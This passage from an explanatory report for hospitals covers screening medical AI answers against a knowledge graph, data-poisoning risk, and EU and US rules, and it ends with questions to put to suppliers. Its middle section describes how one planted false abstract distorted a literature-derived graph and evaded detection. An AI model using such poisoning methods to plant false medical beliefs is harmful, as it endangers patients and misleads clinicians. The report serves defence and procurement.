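| Harmful but missed | 58 | 4 |
| Sound but flagged | 161 | 536 |
| Sound and passed | 124 | 414 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 8% |

Checking the 582 flagged answers at two minutes each would take more than 19 hours, and only about one in 13 would be harmful. Staff would probably soon stop reading the warnings.

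Longer answers could raise the rate of false alarms. The program flagged nearly half of the correct triplets in the test. If its errors were independent and one flagged triplet were enough to flag an answer, it would flag 96% of correct answers containing five triplets.

The lookup itself works well. It had an F1 score of 99.3% when Alber and colleagues tested it on triplets taken straight from the graph and scrambled versions of them. Most of the errors must therefore come from turning prose into triplets and from true facts missing from the graph. The choice of graph matters a lot because the Metathesaurus, which mostly links synonyms, recognised only about 11% of sound relationships. Better extraction and a fuller graph could cut false alarms considerably.

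Even with its present error rates, the program could help a hospital compare two versions of a tool. The hospital could ask both versions the same questions and compare how many answers the program flags. If the new version gave harmful answers 4.8 percentage points more often, the share of its answers flagged would rise by only about 1.7 points, and the hospital would need about 13,000 answers from each version to detect that. A computer can process that many, and clinicians would need to read only a sample of the answers on which the versions differ.

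### A graph compiled from PubMed

The more basic objection is that the graph comes from the same literature as much of the models' medical text. If a false paper has contributed to both, the model's error will pass the screen. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues tested how easily this kind of graph goes wrong. They built one from 3.8 million abstracts and used it to rank drugs by their relevance to a disease. Adding a single false abstract, written by language models, moved 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs they tested from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

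Researchers use such rankings to look for new treatments, but the screen only checks whether a link exists, so another of the paper's tests is more relevant to a hospital. Yang and colleagues wrote a crude false abstract for each of 2,000 drug-disease pairs that had no link in the graph. The four programs they tested, which extract facts from papers, recorded a false link for at least 30% of the pairs.

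The researchers didn't test BIOS, whose software may handle a single odd paper differently. They also put the false abstracts directly into the collection, while a real attacker would have to get one into a journal or onto a preprint server. The route matters because a graph built from preprints was easier to distort than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote than established ones.

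Filtering is an imperfect defence. At its strictest setting, a filter for suspicious links prevented much of the damage but also discarded many true links, and each missing link could cause another false alarm in a screen. When GPT-4 checked for false abstracts, 78.2% of them passed even a strict version of the check.

A fixed graph has the advantage that later papers can't change it. But it also lacks later medical knowledge, so correct advice about a newly approved drug would probably fail in the same way as a claim about the invented supplement Glucarel. Regular updates would fix that but would also let in new false papers. A hospital could reduce both problems by adding new drugs only from their official labels.

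### Answers that cite a guideline

Some tools fetch a clinical guideline and link each answer to the passage it relies on. A clinician who opens the link can check the dose, the type of patient and the guideline's date, none of which the screen checks. Carew, who summarised the poisoning experiment for clinicians, uses medical AI tools such as OpenEvidence to supplement UpToDate, an established reference work, but remains critical of the AI tools' answers.

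A link to a guideline doesn't guarantee that the answer follows it. In the tests described earlier, models often detected that a guideline had changed but didn't fully adopt the change. The test in which PubMed abstracts failed to help the poisoned model is weaker evidence, because its set-up was a poor imitation of a guideline tool. The search covered 23 million abstracts but returned only nine different ones for the whole test.

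For treatment advice, cited guidelines are probably the better safeguard, because a clinician can see why an answer is right or wrong, but this only works if someone opens the links. A hospital could have a pharmacist check 100 answers a month, recording whether each guideline is current, the cited passage supports the answer, and the answer leaves out a warning. At five minutes each, this would take a little over eight hours. If none of the 100 failed, the true failure rate would probably be below 3%.

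### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and for high-risk systems, which include most medical ones. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary requires the names of large public datasets and the period in which any crawler collected pages. Larger companies must also list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, by amount of content.

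A hospital could therefore learn from a summary that a model was trained on Common Crawl, but not which medical pages remained after filtering or whether anyone checked them. A small blog selling a false cure would probably not be in the top 10%.

Article 53 also requires developers to give technical documentation to companies that build products on their models. The documentation includes where the training data came from and how the developer selected it. Many openly released models are exempt. A supplier that built its product on a closed model may have information that isn't public, and the hospital should ask for it.

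For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets standards for training data, including records of its origin. Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the high-risk rules cover the vast majority of AI medical devices, because they apply to any that an outside body must assess. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may not be covered.

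These duties don't apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The European Parliament gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026) gives the date for enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

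| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Public training summaries for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The EU's AI Office can enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2027 | Public summaries for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

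A hospital buying a system now may not benefit from the EU AI Act's rules even after 2028. Before the final vote, Soares (2026) explained in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that a system already on the market when the rules start to apply needs to comply only if someone significantly modifies it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030 in any case, which may help some public hospitals. Other buyers should put the records they want into the contract.

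Mills notes that a buyer can also take on a supplier's duties by repurposing someone else's AI system for a high-risk use. A hospital that sets up a general chatbot to suggest diagnoses could take on those duties.

The rules for AI medical devices may change again. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device makers, wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through the existing device rules alone. The July regulation kept both sets of rules but lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where the device rules give equal protection. On December 3, 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements and asked the Commission for rules specific to AI devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The same reform, which is not yet law, could also let manufacturers support safety claims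 with published studies that have not yet been peer reviewed.

### US device rules and security guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease. A 2016 law exempts some software for health professionals if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A tool that summarises guidelines for doctors may therefore reach a hospital without FDA review.

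In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA asked manufacturers of the AI devices it reviews to describe where their training data came from and how they collected it. It also included data poisoning among the security threats to consider. Such guidance isn't binding. Makers of internet-connected devices must by law give the FDA a list of their software components, but that list doesn't cover the documents in a training corpus.

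The 2025 joint guidance *AI Data Security* is voluntary too, but it is closer to what a hospital needs. Besides hashes and digital signatures, it recommends that developers be able to give assurances about the sources of their training data. It also advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a model's training data contained no known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known problems, a developer who has never looked for planted medical text could honestly sign one, so the hospital should also ask what the developer searched for.

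### Questions for a supplier

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which model is the product built on? | The developer, exact version and training cut-off, with the public training summary if there is one |
| Where did its medical text come from? | Each source's share after repetition, the date of the copy and who could edit it, for the general model as well as any later medical training |
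| How did you clean that text? | The date of the last retraction check, the treatment of comments and old books, and measured rates of missed errors and false alarms |
| How did you test for false beliefs about the drugs we use most? | Results for each drug, including summaries and decisions with live search off, and the answers themselves as well as the scores |
| What does the product consult when it answers? | A list of guidelines with their dates, how often they are updated, and links to the passages used |
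| Has a regulator assessed it for the use we plan? | A certificate or clearance number whose stated purpose matches that use, or the legal reason for an exemption |
| What happens if we find a false answer? | A named contact, a deadline, a search for similar errors, and notice before the model changes |

A supplier that builds on a closed model may not be able to answer the question about medical text. If so, it should say so and show what it asked the developer for and what it received. The hospital could then restrict the tool to tasks such as summarising a letter, where staff can check every answer against the source document, and not use it for treatment advice.
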